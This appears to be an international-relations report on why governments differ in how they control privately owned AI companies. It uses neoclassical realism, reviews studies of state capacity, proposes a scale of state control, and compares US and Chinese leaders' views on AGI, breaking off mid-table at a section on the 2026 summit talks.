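Companies make most of the investment in AI. Amazon, Google and Meta put $100 billion, $85 billion and $72 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper notes that sums like these far exceed what the vast majority of states spend on national security. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A handful of firms therefore own a large part of what gives America its lead.

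Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index as Caixin Global (2026) summarised it. Comparing private investment alone overstates the American lead in investment over China because it leaves out Chinese government funds. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that these funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Chinese companies still earn far less from AI. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

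### What a state could lose

Large government AI programmes are poor evidence that the pressure is strong, because they are among the policies the theory has to explain. The evidence has to come from what AI can do now or may soon be able to do.

Hacking is the best-documented danger. UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average. One of them finished the attack in six of its ten attempts, and another in seven. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks should be harder to break into. But a government whose rival has much better models would have good reason to worry about its own networks.

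The possible economic loss is also large, though speculative. CSIS cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. How those gains would divide between leading and lagging countries is much harder to estimate.

On military power, *AI Sovereignty* compares generations of AI models to generations of combat aircraft. A small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, so a state with older models might not be able to make up for them with numbers. The paper presents this as an analogy and describes its measures as notional. It also cites a more concrete danger, Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. A state can therefore lose ground when a rival damages its infrastructure, as well as when the rival builds faster.

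Lonergan and Jensen doubt that falling behind in AI would threaten a great power's survival. They argue for restraint, a grand strategy of fewer military commitments abroad, and say a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. They think nuclear deterrence protects the United States whether or not China leads in AI. China could make the same argument about its own arsenal. The argument depends on AI not helping one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and it offers little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons or an ally that has them.

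On this evidence, the pressure is strong. A state that fell far behind in AI would probably lose a good deal of economic growth and network security. It might also lose its military independence, but this has not yet been shown.

### Why nobody can see the deadline

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than a decade. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, according to the news site Digg. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

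Some of this spread comes from different definitions, since automating all work is harder than building a minimal version of AGI. The disagreement still matters to a government deciding whether to build a chip industry. A programme that produces results in 2033 would be too late if Patel is right, but years early if Erdil is right.

Measured AI progress is very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

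At that rate, a gap of a few months is large. If Chinese and American models improve equally fast, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader can. When time horizons doubled every seven months, the same lag would have meant tasks half as long. So a lead that stays constant in months can grow in practical importance. But this calculation applies a trend in software tasks to gaps measured on other tests, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

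No one can show which lead in AI would be decisive. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a head start of a few months could grow into a gap that no rival can close. But capabilities spread quickly. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) argues that AI capabilities spread rapidly through commercial platforms and open-source software, but that developing the most advanced models still depends on scarce infrastructure and a few supply chains.

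Outsiders also see only the models that companies release. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models when Kimi K3 appeared. If so, the comparison understated the American lead. Soviet power was easier to measure in 1945 because officials could count divisions, though they struggled to judge what it meant.

Governments also disagree about what would work. One example is American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping them and calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The German broadcaster DW describes how the same controls led Chinese firms to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology, and *Chinese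 AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes firms making up for scarce chips through efficiency. The controls may have both held China back and taught its engineers to manage with fewer chips, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

### What this means for the theory

Because the threat, its timing and the best response are all uncertain, domestic filters should influence policy more here than in most contests between great powers.

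If the pressure were weak, governments could still differ, but they would have little reason to impose heavy burdens on companies or taxpayers. If it were strong and clear, similar states should act similarly. When it is strong but unclear, governments feel they must act without knowing which action would help, so leaders have to rely on what they already believe about the technology. Since most of the serious options are expensive or intrusive, a government's choice will also depend on what it can extract from its firms and what its society will accept.

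Uncertainty might instead make states behave more alike. Offensive realists expect governments to plan for the worst, and a government that feared AGI by 2028 would build as fast as it could, whatever the average forecast. Worst-case planning may well explain why so many states are investing in AI at once. But it gives them little reason to choose between buying from private companies, subsidising them and taking them over, because a government in a hurry could do any of these.

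Analysts could also use low clarity to explain away any policy, so the theory needs to make predictions that events could contradict. One prediction is that as the signals become clearer, for example because one state uses AI to win a conflict quickly, the policies of similarly placed states should converge. If they stay as far apart as before, the differences came from something other than unclear pressure.

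### Why the United States and China are not a matched pair

A clean test would compare two states under the same pressure, and the United States and China come closest. Both are nuclear powers and far ahead of everyone else in AI, while states without leading companies worry mainly about access to foreign models. But the American and Chinese positions differ in two ways that no domestic factor explains.

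China is short of chips, partly because the United States has deliberately restricted its supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory and get about nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, a gap of about a hundredfold. China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. The United States is vulnerable too, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory.

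The United States leads China in AI, so it has more to lose from leaks and copying. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though Osmonbekov reports that analysts also see other reasons for China's progress. China can see from American models what is possible and which directions are worth trying, so its technical goal is clearer than America's, even though its means of reaching it are more limited. This fits Taliaferro's expectation that a capable state in danger will copy the leading power.

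Some contrasts between Washington and Beijing therefore need no domestic explanation. A country cut off from the best chips will try to make its own and to use the ones it has more efficiently, whatever its form of government, and the leading country will try to stay ahead. Domestic filters have to explain the remaining contrasts, above all in how each government deals with the companies that own the technology.

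## What does the theory predict for privately held AI, and what have studies found so far?

Scholars have begun to apply theories of state behaviour to AI, but few ask why governments differ so much in how they treat the companies that own it. Most study how competition changes the state itself, or how armed forces adopt AI. Their work is still useful here because they have had to decide how to measure outside pressure, leaders' beliefs and a government's capacity to act.

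### Rivalry and the growth of the state

*Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that European rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies because they needed them to win wars, but replaces war with competition over AI. In Wang's account, a country's elites agree to strengthen the state when they see that competition as a serious threat or opportunity, and they invest more when they perceive a sharper rivalry.

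The argument resembles Rose's sequence, except that Wang treats state capacity as a result of outside pressure rather than a filter on it. State capacity can be both, as Meiji Japan showed, so a researcher has to say whether the capacity or the pressure came first in a given case.

Wang read what the highest executive and legislative bodies had published about AI since 2017, then rated four kinds of state capacity.

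| Capacity | What it covers | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Obtaining capital, data and other resources from society | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Coercive | Directing companies and agencies by non-market means | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery | Coordinating the parties and providing research networks and training | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
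| Informational | Collecting and analysing data for policy | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

American officials described AI as a promising technology in 2017 and as a contest for global dominance by 2025. In 2023 the US government issued nine orders, plans and acts at ministerial level or above. It also restricted exports of advanced chips to hold China back. Singapore has no comparable rival, but its leaders called AI a matter of national survival as early as 2019 and set up a National AI Office.

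French leaders worried about falling behind without naming a specific competitor. A 2018 report warned that France might become "a data colony" of the United States and China, and in 2025 President Macron personally helped the French start-up Mistral AI reach a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Brazil faced no serious rival and published its first comprehensive strategy only in 2021. Its government first officially linked AI to national sovereignty in 2024, in a plan worth about $4 billion.

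The ratings of state capacity broadly follow how strongly leaders perceived the competition, with the United States at the top and Brazil at the bottom. But Wang chose four countries in which state capacity had grown, to look for a cause they shared. The sample therefore has no government that perceived strong competition and did nothing, and none that built up its capacity without perceiving competition. Differences in degree among the four provide a little evidence, but the United States is also much richer than Brazil and leads the world in AI, which could explain the same ranking. Informational capacity is strong in all four countries, regardless of how strongly their leaders perceived the competition.

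Wang also counts official statements that reflect elites' perceptions as evidence of capacity-building, so some of the correlation between perceptions and capacity-building may come from the method.

Wang rates American extractive capacity as very strong partly because of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced in 2025. Wang describes the project as led by the state and carried out by companies, but the companies pledged to raise the money themselves. In Zakaria's terms, Stargate is therefore evidence of national power but little evidence of state power. Counting company spending as the government's own overstates Washington's ability to get what it wants from those companies.

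### Why American control over military AI experts kept changing

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) is more relevant to private ownership. It examines how the US government tried to control the private experts who develop autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Between the 1990s and the early 2020s, the government changed its main method of control three times.

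In Johansen and Kruck's explanation, governments want experts who are both highly competent and easy to control. But strict control makes experts less useful, and leaving them alone lets them neglect what the government needs or sell to its rivals. How much control officials choose depends on two conditions. Rapid technological change makes private expertise more valuable, so officials tend to interfere less. Strong geopolitical competition makes officials less willing to tolerate companies' independence. Johansen and Kruck match each of the four combinations of these conditions to a period.

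| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building: government and companies pool their resources (1990s) | Centralised capacity-building: government develops its own expertise (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation: voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts (2000s to mid-2010s) | Hard regulation: binding rules, monitoring and sanctions (early 2020s) |

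They measure competition partly by defence spending. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measure technological change by patents and the computing power that developers used to train AI models. The average yearly number of AI patents worldwide almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, levelled off for most of the 2010s, and rose by 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022.

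Each method also disappointed the officials who used it, which helped lead to the next. In the soft-regulation years, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a programme to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon struggled to supervise the work, and the Army eventually cancelled it. When the government then tried to build more expertise of its own, it could not compete with private employers for staff. The Navy set out to develop a semi-autonomous combat drone, changed its requirements several times and got a drone for refuelling other aircraft instead.

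Johansen and Kruck state in advance that their theory would be refuted if the two conditions and the method of control did not correlate over time. They also test rival explanations. Party ideology does not explain the pattern well, because the light regulation of the Bush years continued through Obama's first term, and the build-up of government expertise began under Obama and peaked under Trump. Business lobbying does not explain it well either, since the later export controls hurt American chipmakers.

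They use neoclassical realism only to define geopolitical competition, not as their own theory. Their definition covers both the distribution of military power and how threatening each state finds its rivals. Their measure of outside pressure therefore includes perception, which is a domestic filter. The ratio of American to Chinese military spending barely changed between 2015 and the early 2020s, so they rely on Washington's growing fear of Chinese intentions to argue that the rivalry had reached a new urgency.

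The results are a problem for explanations that put great weight on domestic factors, because American institutions changed little in these decades and so cannot explain why the government kept changing its methods. A neoclassical realist could answer that institutions explain differences between countries, and that Johansen and Kruck studied only one. They expect similar patterns in India, Israel and Britain, and think that even China has to balance competence against control, but they leave that comparison to future research.

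The evidence is also thin because there are only four periods for four combinations. Each prediction therefore rests on a single case, and one doubtful classification could upset the result. The study classifies technological change in the late 2010s as moderate, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If change was strong in those years, the theory predicts hard regulation, but the government was building up its own expertise at the time.

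Armed forces are almost the only lawful buyers of autonomous weapons, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose AI models mostly to businesses and consumers. A Pentagon contract therefore gives Washington less influence over a frontier AI company than over an arms manufacturer.

### Studies that adopt neoclassical realism by name

Four other studies cite neoclassical realism as their framework, but only one uses it to form a falsifiable hypothesis about domestic filters.

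Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, asks why the United States and China organise military AI differently under similar pressure. By "algorithmic bipolarity" Şahin means a world in which data, algorithms and computing power are concentrated around these two countries. The pressure comes from growing competition over algorithms, the increasing volume of data and the faster pace of military decisions. The outcome to explain is whether a state develops military AI through a central authority or a looser network of agencies, companies and universities. Between the two, Şahin places four filters:

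- the type of political regime
- the organisation of relations between the state and industry
- strategic culture and leaders' perceptions
- the law on who owns and may use data

Şahin concludes that the United States and China want much the same things from military AI, such as faster decisions and better use of sensor data, but produce it differently. Şahin calls the American model "Network-Based" and the Chinese one "State-Centered". As neoclassical realists would expect, international pressure explains why the two countries have similar goals, and domestic filters explain why they produce military AI differently.

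The two countries differ on all four filters, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters. One filter also overlaps with the outcome, because a state that organises its relations with industry centrally will almost by definition have a centralised model of military AI. The American model has also become more centralised while the type of regime stayed the same, so regime type cannot explain that change. In Project Maven, which began in 2017, the Pentagon worked with companies to analyse drone images, and it later created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to set common standards.

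Şahin also suggests that other countries will lean towards the power whose model is closer to their own institutions. Centralised governments would align more with China, and pluralist, market-based ones more with the United States. Researchers could test this prediction against what governments buy, provided they account for price and for whether the US government permits the sale.

*A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience* also cites Rose, but it does not trace how any filter changes policy. It compares the two countries' military doctrines, organisations and weapons programmes. Its conclusion contains a contrast that a neoclassical realist could use. China has official mechanisms that bring private companies into military research, while the Pentagon depends on funding and contracts, and Silicon Valley companies may be reluctant to work with it. This is a difference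 in state-society relations, which the paper describes without testing whether it has any effect. The paper warns that public sources say far more about commercial AI than about military programmes.

Simbar and Fasihi Moghadam Lakani (2025), in *China's AI Development Goals in International Relations (2006-2024)*, examine a longer series of Chinese plans than earlier authors, most of whom relied on one or two documents from 2015 and 2017. They find that Beijing wants AI to strengthen the economy, narrow the military gap with other major powers and eventually shift the balance of power peacefully. They treat the perceptions of China's leaders as the link between international pressure and these goals. But they infer those perceptions largely from the plans, which are the policy they want to explain, and they do not compare China with a state whose leaders saw the situation differently.

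Neoclassical realist vocabulary adds least to the analysis in Alexopoulos's (2026) master's thesis, *The Disruptive Force of Technology in International Relations*, which covers the war in Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China. Its five hypotheses include the claims that cheap autonomous systems help weaker states and that AI makes states more suspicious of one another. None concerns a domestic filter, and a structural realist could accept all five.

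### Is Chinese AI governance centralised?

Researchers have to agree on what a policy is before they can say that domestic factors explain it, and they do not agree about China. Şahin uses China as the model of central direction, while Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, rate its AI governance as the most decentralised of eight countries.

Sun and Chen ask whether income per head, research capacity and ethical risk explain how centrally a state governs AI. They are not realists, and their explanation does not include international pressure. They use fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully each country belongs to a category, then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. China scored 0.97 for decentralisation, the United States 0.88 and Russia 0.02. Rich countries with strong research tended to decentralise,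 and those with weaker research tended to centralise.

The Chinese score is based partly on counts of local AI policies, open models and developer communities, and China has many of each. Beijing and Shenzhen have their own AI plans, and Shanghai passed the country's first provincial-level AI regulation in 2022. But these counts measure how many organisations take part in governing AI, not whether a company can refuse an instruction from the central government. Local authorities in China also answer to the same ruling party. Both ratings may therefore be reasonable measures of different things.

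The finding about rich countries with strong research is also fragile. When Sun and Chen applied a stricter threshold, high income and strong research went with decentralisation only if ethical risk was also high. Singapore did not fit the pattern even under the original threshold. Sun and Chen attribute this exception to its tradition of central planning, a domestic factor that was not among their original three.

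### A scale of state control

For privately held AI, the most useful outcome to measure is the degree of state control, meaning how far a government can override a company's decisions about its AI. Researchers can rank it on an ordered scale.

| Level | What the government does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buying | Pays for AI services as a customer | Whether to sell, and on what terms |
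| 2. Subsidy | Offers money, land, electricity or chips, often with conditions | Whether to accept the conditions |
| 3. Part-ownership | Holds shares without control | Management and most strategy |
| 4. Release controls | Can delay or forbid the release, sale or export of a model | What to develop, and how |
| 5. Compulsion | Orders the company to provide a service, hand over a model or put the state's work first | Most business outside the order |
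| 6. Nationalisation | Owns and controls the company | Nothing against the state's wishes |

The levels are ranked, but the steps between them may differ in size. Moving from subsidy to a small shareholding may matter much less than moving from release controls to compulsion. The ranking can also be wrong in particular cases. A small stake with a right of veto may give a government more influence than a large one without votes, and a company that depends on one very large government contract may be easier to influence than one in which the state holds a few shares. Coders should therefore look at the rights a government has obtained, not just the name of the instrument.

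Because governments often use several instruments at once, a simple rule is to record the highest level a government has put into force in a given period and list its other instruments separately, along with any threats and proposals. Laws that apply to companies in general, such as privacy or competition rules, count only if they let the government direct what an AI company develops or releases.

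The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) notes that the term "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and opposes both. The distinction may matter little to an opponent of all state involvement, but a researcher who called both forms nationalization would give the same label to a government with a minority shareholding and one that runs the company. The researcher would also miss governments that compel companies without owning a stake in them.

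The scale omits the centralised capacity-building that Johansen and Kruck describe, because a government that sets up its own laboratory reduces its dependence on private companies without controlling them. It also covers only the government's side of the relationship. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list ways companies and states strengthen or weaken each other. Subsidies and priority access to chips can make a company more powerful, and companies can lobby, keep the details of their models secret or threaten to move abroad. A government at level 2 may therefore be creating a company that will be harder to control later.

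### Scoring the filters before the decision

To make a prediction, scholars have to score the domestic filters using evidence from before the decision. The table scores leaders' perceptions, state capacity and social consent, which here means how far companies, legislators, courts and the public accept state control. Each prediction compares states under similar international pressure.

| Filter | Evidence from before the decision | Prediction | What would count against it |
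|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Intelligence assessments, private papers, testimony and speeches about when a rival might gain a lasting lead in AI | Governments whose leaders expect an early and lasting lead choose a higher degree of control | Leaders who see AI as an ordinary industry impose equally strict control |
| Capacity | Tax revenue, computing power in government hands, officials able to assess advanced models, and existing legal powers | Governments with little capacity stay at the levels that need a company's agreement, even when leaders are alarmed | A government with few of these resources successfully compels a leading company |
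| Social consent | Opinion polls, votes in the legislature, court rulings, lobbying and protests by companies' staff | Where consent is low, the final measure comes later, is weaker than leaders first proposed or includes compensation | Leaders get their first proposal just as easily where opposition is strong |

National AI strategies may be a convenient source for leaders' perceptions, but they are also policies, so a researcher can use a 2023 strategy to predict a decision in 2026 but not to explain the 2023 strategy itself. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts the strategies' aims into twelve kinds of objective and reports that 85 per cent of the strategies mention ethical or responsible AI and 45 per cent mention national security. Security is most prominent in the strategies of the United States, China and countries aligned with them. Researchers could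 use this kind of coding to compare many countries at once. However, *Who Can Change Course?* cautions that such documents show what institutions hope to do, and that evidence of what they actually do must come from elsewhere.

The Cairo Review's article argues that whether and when Washington or Beijing takes total control will depend mainly on how each perceives the risks, but also on possible leaps in AI development. A neoclassical realist would add that two governments that perceive the same risks may still act differently if one lacks the staff to run an AI company or expects the courts to stop it.

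Capacity is hard to observe. Wang's four categories would be a useful checklist if researchers left out private spending. But a government with strong powers may rarely need to use them, because companies that expect an order often comply before it arrives. Its recorded control would then be low even though its influence was great. Researchers can partly correct for this by looking at what happened the last time a company refused.

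Social consent can also change during the policy process. Leaders may campaign for support, as Truman did in 1947, so a poll taken a year before a decision may not show how much opposition they will face. Comparing the first proposal with the final measure helps show this opposition, although leaders who expect to lose may never make a proposal.

### How the filters combine

Even with accurate scores for each filter, the theory needs a rule for combining them. The example below uses invented scores, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), for two imaginary states under the same international pressure.

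| | Perception | Capacity | Social consent | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 1 |
| State B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An analyst could score two states from 1 to 3 on their leaders' alarm, society's support for those leaders, and the government's money, expertise and legal power. State A scores 3, 3 and 1, while State B scores 2 on each. If the analyst averages the scores, A gets 2.33 and B gets 2, so A should control its AI companies more tightly. If the lowest score limits the whole, A gets 1 and B gets 2, and the prediction reverses. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the policy could therefore explain either result.

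Earlier neoclassical realists disagree about how the filters combine. Taliaferro's model implies something like a weakest-link rule, since low state power is enough to stop a threatened state from changing in the short run. In Christensen's account, one filter can partly make up for another, because determined leaders can build support that was missing at first. Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell give leaders' beliefs the most weight in a crisis, which favours State A, but this does not settle how far a strong score on one filter can offset a weak score on another.

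Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, which an ordered scale does not guarantee. The weakest-link rule does not need equal steps, but it assumes that a score of 1 on capacity is as serious an obstacle as a score of 1 on consent. It may also suit some levels of control better than others, because a government needs considerable expertise to run a frontier AI company but very little to buy a subscription from one. State A could therefore spend heavily on AI services while being unable to nationalise their supplier.

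Evidence could help to choose between the rules. Suppose a rival's breakthrough alarms State B's leaders and raises its perception score from 2 to 3, while capacity and consent stay the same. Its average rises to 2.33, so averaging predicts tighter control. Its lowest score is still 2, so the weakest-link rule predicts no change. Until neoclassical realists choose one rule, the theory makes no definite prediction about which of the two states will control its AI companies more tightly.

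## Do national leaders agree on what artificial general intelligence would change?

Leaders disagree, and few have said much about AGI specifically. American officials mostly describe AI as a race that one country will win. Xi Jinping describes it as a technology that China should spread through its economy and that must stay under human control. French and Indian leaders worry more about who will own and supply AI than about machines outperforming people.

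Leaders can disagree about when AGI will arrive, whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting lead, and whether people could lose control of it. Two leaders can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the others. Neoclassical realists should expect tighter control of AI companies where leaders foresee an early and lasting lead. Leaders who fear that people could lose control of AI have a separate reason to tighten control of these companies, even if they don't think countries are racing to build AGI.

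### Washington agrees on the race but not on AGI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and compares it to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set world standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is mainly a claim about market share, and it could be true even if nobody ever built AGI. The plan also criticises large organisations for being slow to adopt the AI they can already buy.

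The National Security Strategy of November 2025 mentions AI mostly in lists. It calls for American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to lead the world, and it includes AI among the technologies that will decide future military power. Officials who all expected AGI within a few years would probably have written more about AI.

Senior American officials did not all expect AGI soon. In August 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that forecasts of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels instead of one pulling away. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Vice President JD Vance had sounded less sure that May, when he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes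 human control within a few years, but that he doubted the United States could pause if China might not. Jacob Helberg, who became an under secretary of state in 2025, had sat on the congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

For a time the disagreement mattered little, because both camps wanted American companies to build quickly. Officials who doubted that AGI was near saw no need for heavy regulation, while those who thought it might be near wanted to reach it before China. In Schweller's terms, the administration had an elite consensus about the rival but not about how soon the danger would arrive. But the two beliefs lead to different policies on chip exports. Officials who think computing power will soon decide a final contest have every reason to withhold chips from China, while those who expect a long commercial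 rivalry may prefer to sell them and keep Chinese customers dependent.

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports his stated reason, which was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to Fox News, Trump also claimed a large lead over China and said "whoever wins super intelligence wins". There was no official transcript when Stan wrote, and news outlets' versions of the speech differed in places.

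AI companies use "superintelligence" for systems that would far exceed human ability, but Trump used it as a new name for AI in general. A reference to "super intelligence" in an American document written after that speech could therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. His remark about winning is more informative, since it implies a contest with a final result. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates by comparing them to warnings about climate change. Only days earlier, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Trump's public position is thus that the prize is very large and the danger small, and he concluded that governments should encourage the technology.

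Belief in the race already goes with more state involvement. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a comparison by a Brussels think tank, finds that the 2025 plan moved federal policy from a market-driven approach towards state influence over every layer of AI technology, with beating China as the main stated reason. This fits the theory's prediction, but the evidence for both the belief and the policy comes from the same plan, so it cannot show that one caused the other.

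### Beijing wants AI in everything

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and software and for AI development strongly oriented towards applications. He described both the opportunities and the risks of AI as unprecedented. That July he questioned whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. This suggests he did not expect computing power to decide a contest for supremacy soon, although he may only have objected to waste.

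The State Council, China's cabinet, turned this emphasis into targets in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" initiative. The targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. The initiative covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In October 2025, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Party called for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's use in industry.

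In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. CERRE describes Chinese policy as consistent since then, with its focus now widening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

*Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) helps explain how both governments can want to lead but mean different things by it. The paper distinguishes "leading", which means having the best technology, from "leadership", which means setting rules and standards that other countries choose to follow. A country can buy or copy a product without becoming a follower. Japanese carmakers, for example, studied Ford's assembly lines closely and later overtook the Americans.

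Fang and Zhang conclude from American and Chinese policy documents of 2016 to 2025 that Washington combined technical progress with ethical rules, alliances and measures against China, while Beijing concentrated on infrastructure and standards. Both scholars work at universities in Beijing, and like Chinese diplomats, they describe China as guided by "mutual benefit". Their American documents span several administrations, so the emphasis on ethical rules fits Trump's second term less well. The distinction is still useful because a government that wants to lead in the technology can imagine a point at which it has won, while one that wants other countries to adopt its standards has to keep persuading them.

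### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Specialists disagree about whether the application targets are China's real aim or only the public part of it. The disagreement starts with how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a category that would include any large language model. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo urged officials to attach importance to it. Some read this as a decision to pursue human-level AI, and others as a reaction to chatbots.

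William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that China is seriously pursuing AGI by several routes, including AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns through robots. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has urged the government to treat AGI as it once treated the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only the beginning and superintelligence the aim.

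Others think the Chinese government is mainly interested in productivity. AI Plus sets targets for using AI but none for reaching AGI, and Xi's statements stress industry and self-reliance. Fang and Zhang cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that China is worse than the United States at turning new technologies into standard products across many industries. If so, China has an economic reason for AI Plus, which targets this weakness. A country that fixes it could gain more from AI than the country that invented the best model.

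The two sides disagree partly about whether companies' aims show what their government wants. If Beijing shares the ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek, then China is racing. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the same ambition, and few people would infer from this that the American government shares it. The inference is stronger in China, where the government has more influence over companies, although it could still tolerate a goal it did not set.

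A second difficulty is that the two aims support each other. Wide use of AI brings companies revenue and creates demand for Chinese chips, and both would help a later attempt at AGI, so a government could promote applications whether or not it also wanted AGI. China's chip shortage makes its motives even harder to read. Leaders who fully believed in a race might avoid one they expected to lose and concentrate on applications until Chinese factories could supply enough chips.

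Beijing's publications suggest that its main policy is spreading AI and that AGI is a secondary aim. They are evidence of its priorities but reveal little about what Xi thinks AGI would do if it arrived, and the absence of AGI from the application targets does not prove that nobody in the leadership has planned for it.

### What each side reported from the 2026 talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI three times in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed on talks about AI between the two governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo calls the two countries "leading AI powers" that need to work together. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump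 aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

US and Chinese officials planned their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At talks before the summit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House then announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported Xi's 24 September remarks to Trump in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能* (2026).

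Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published an account by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific American account the next day in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese leader's remarks or Chinese account |
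|---|---|---|
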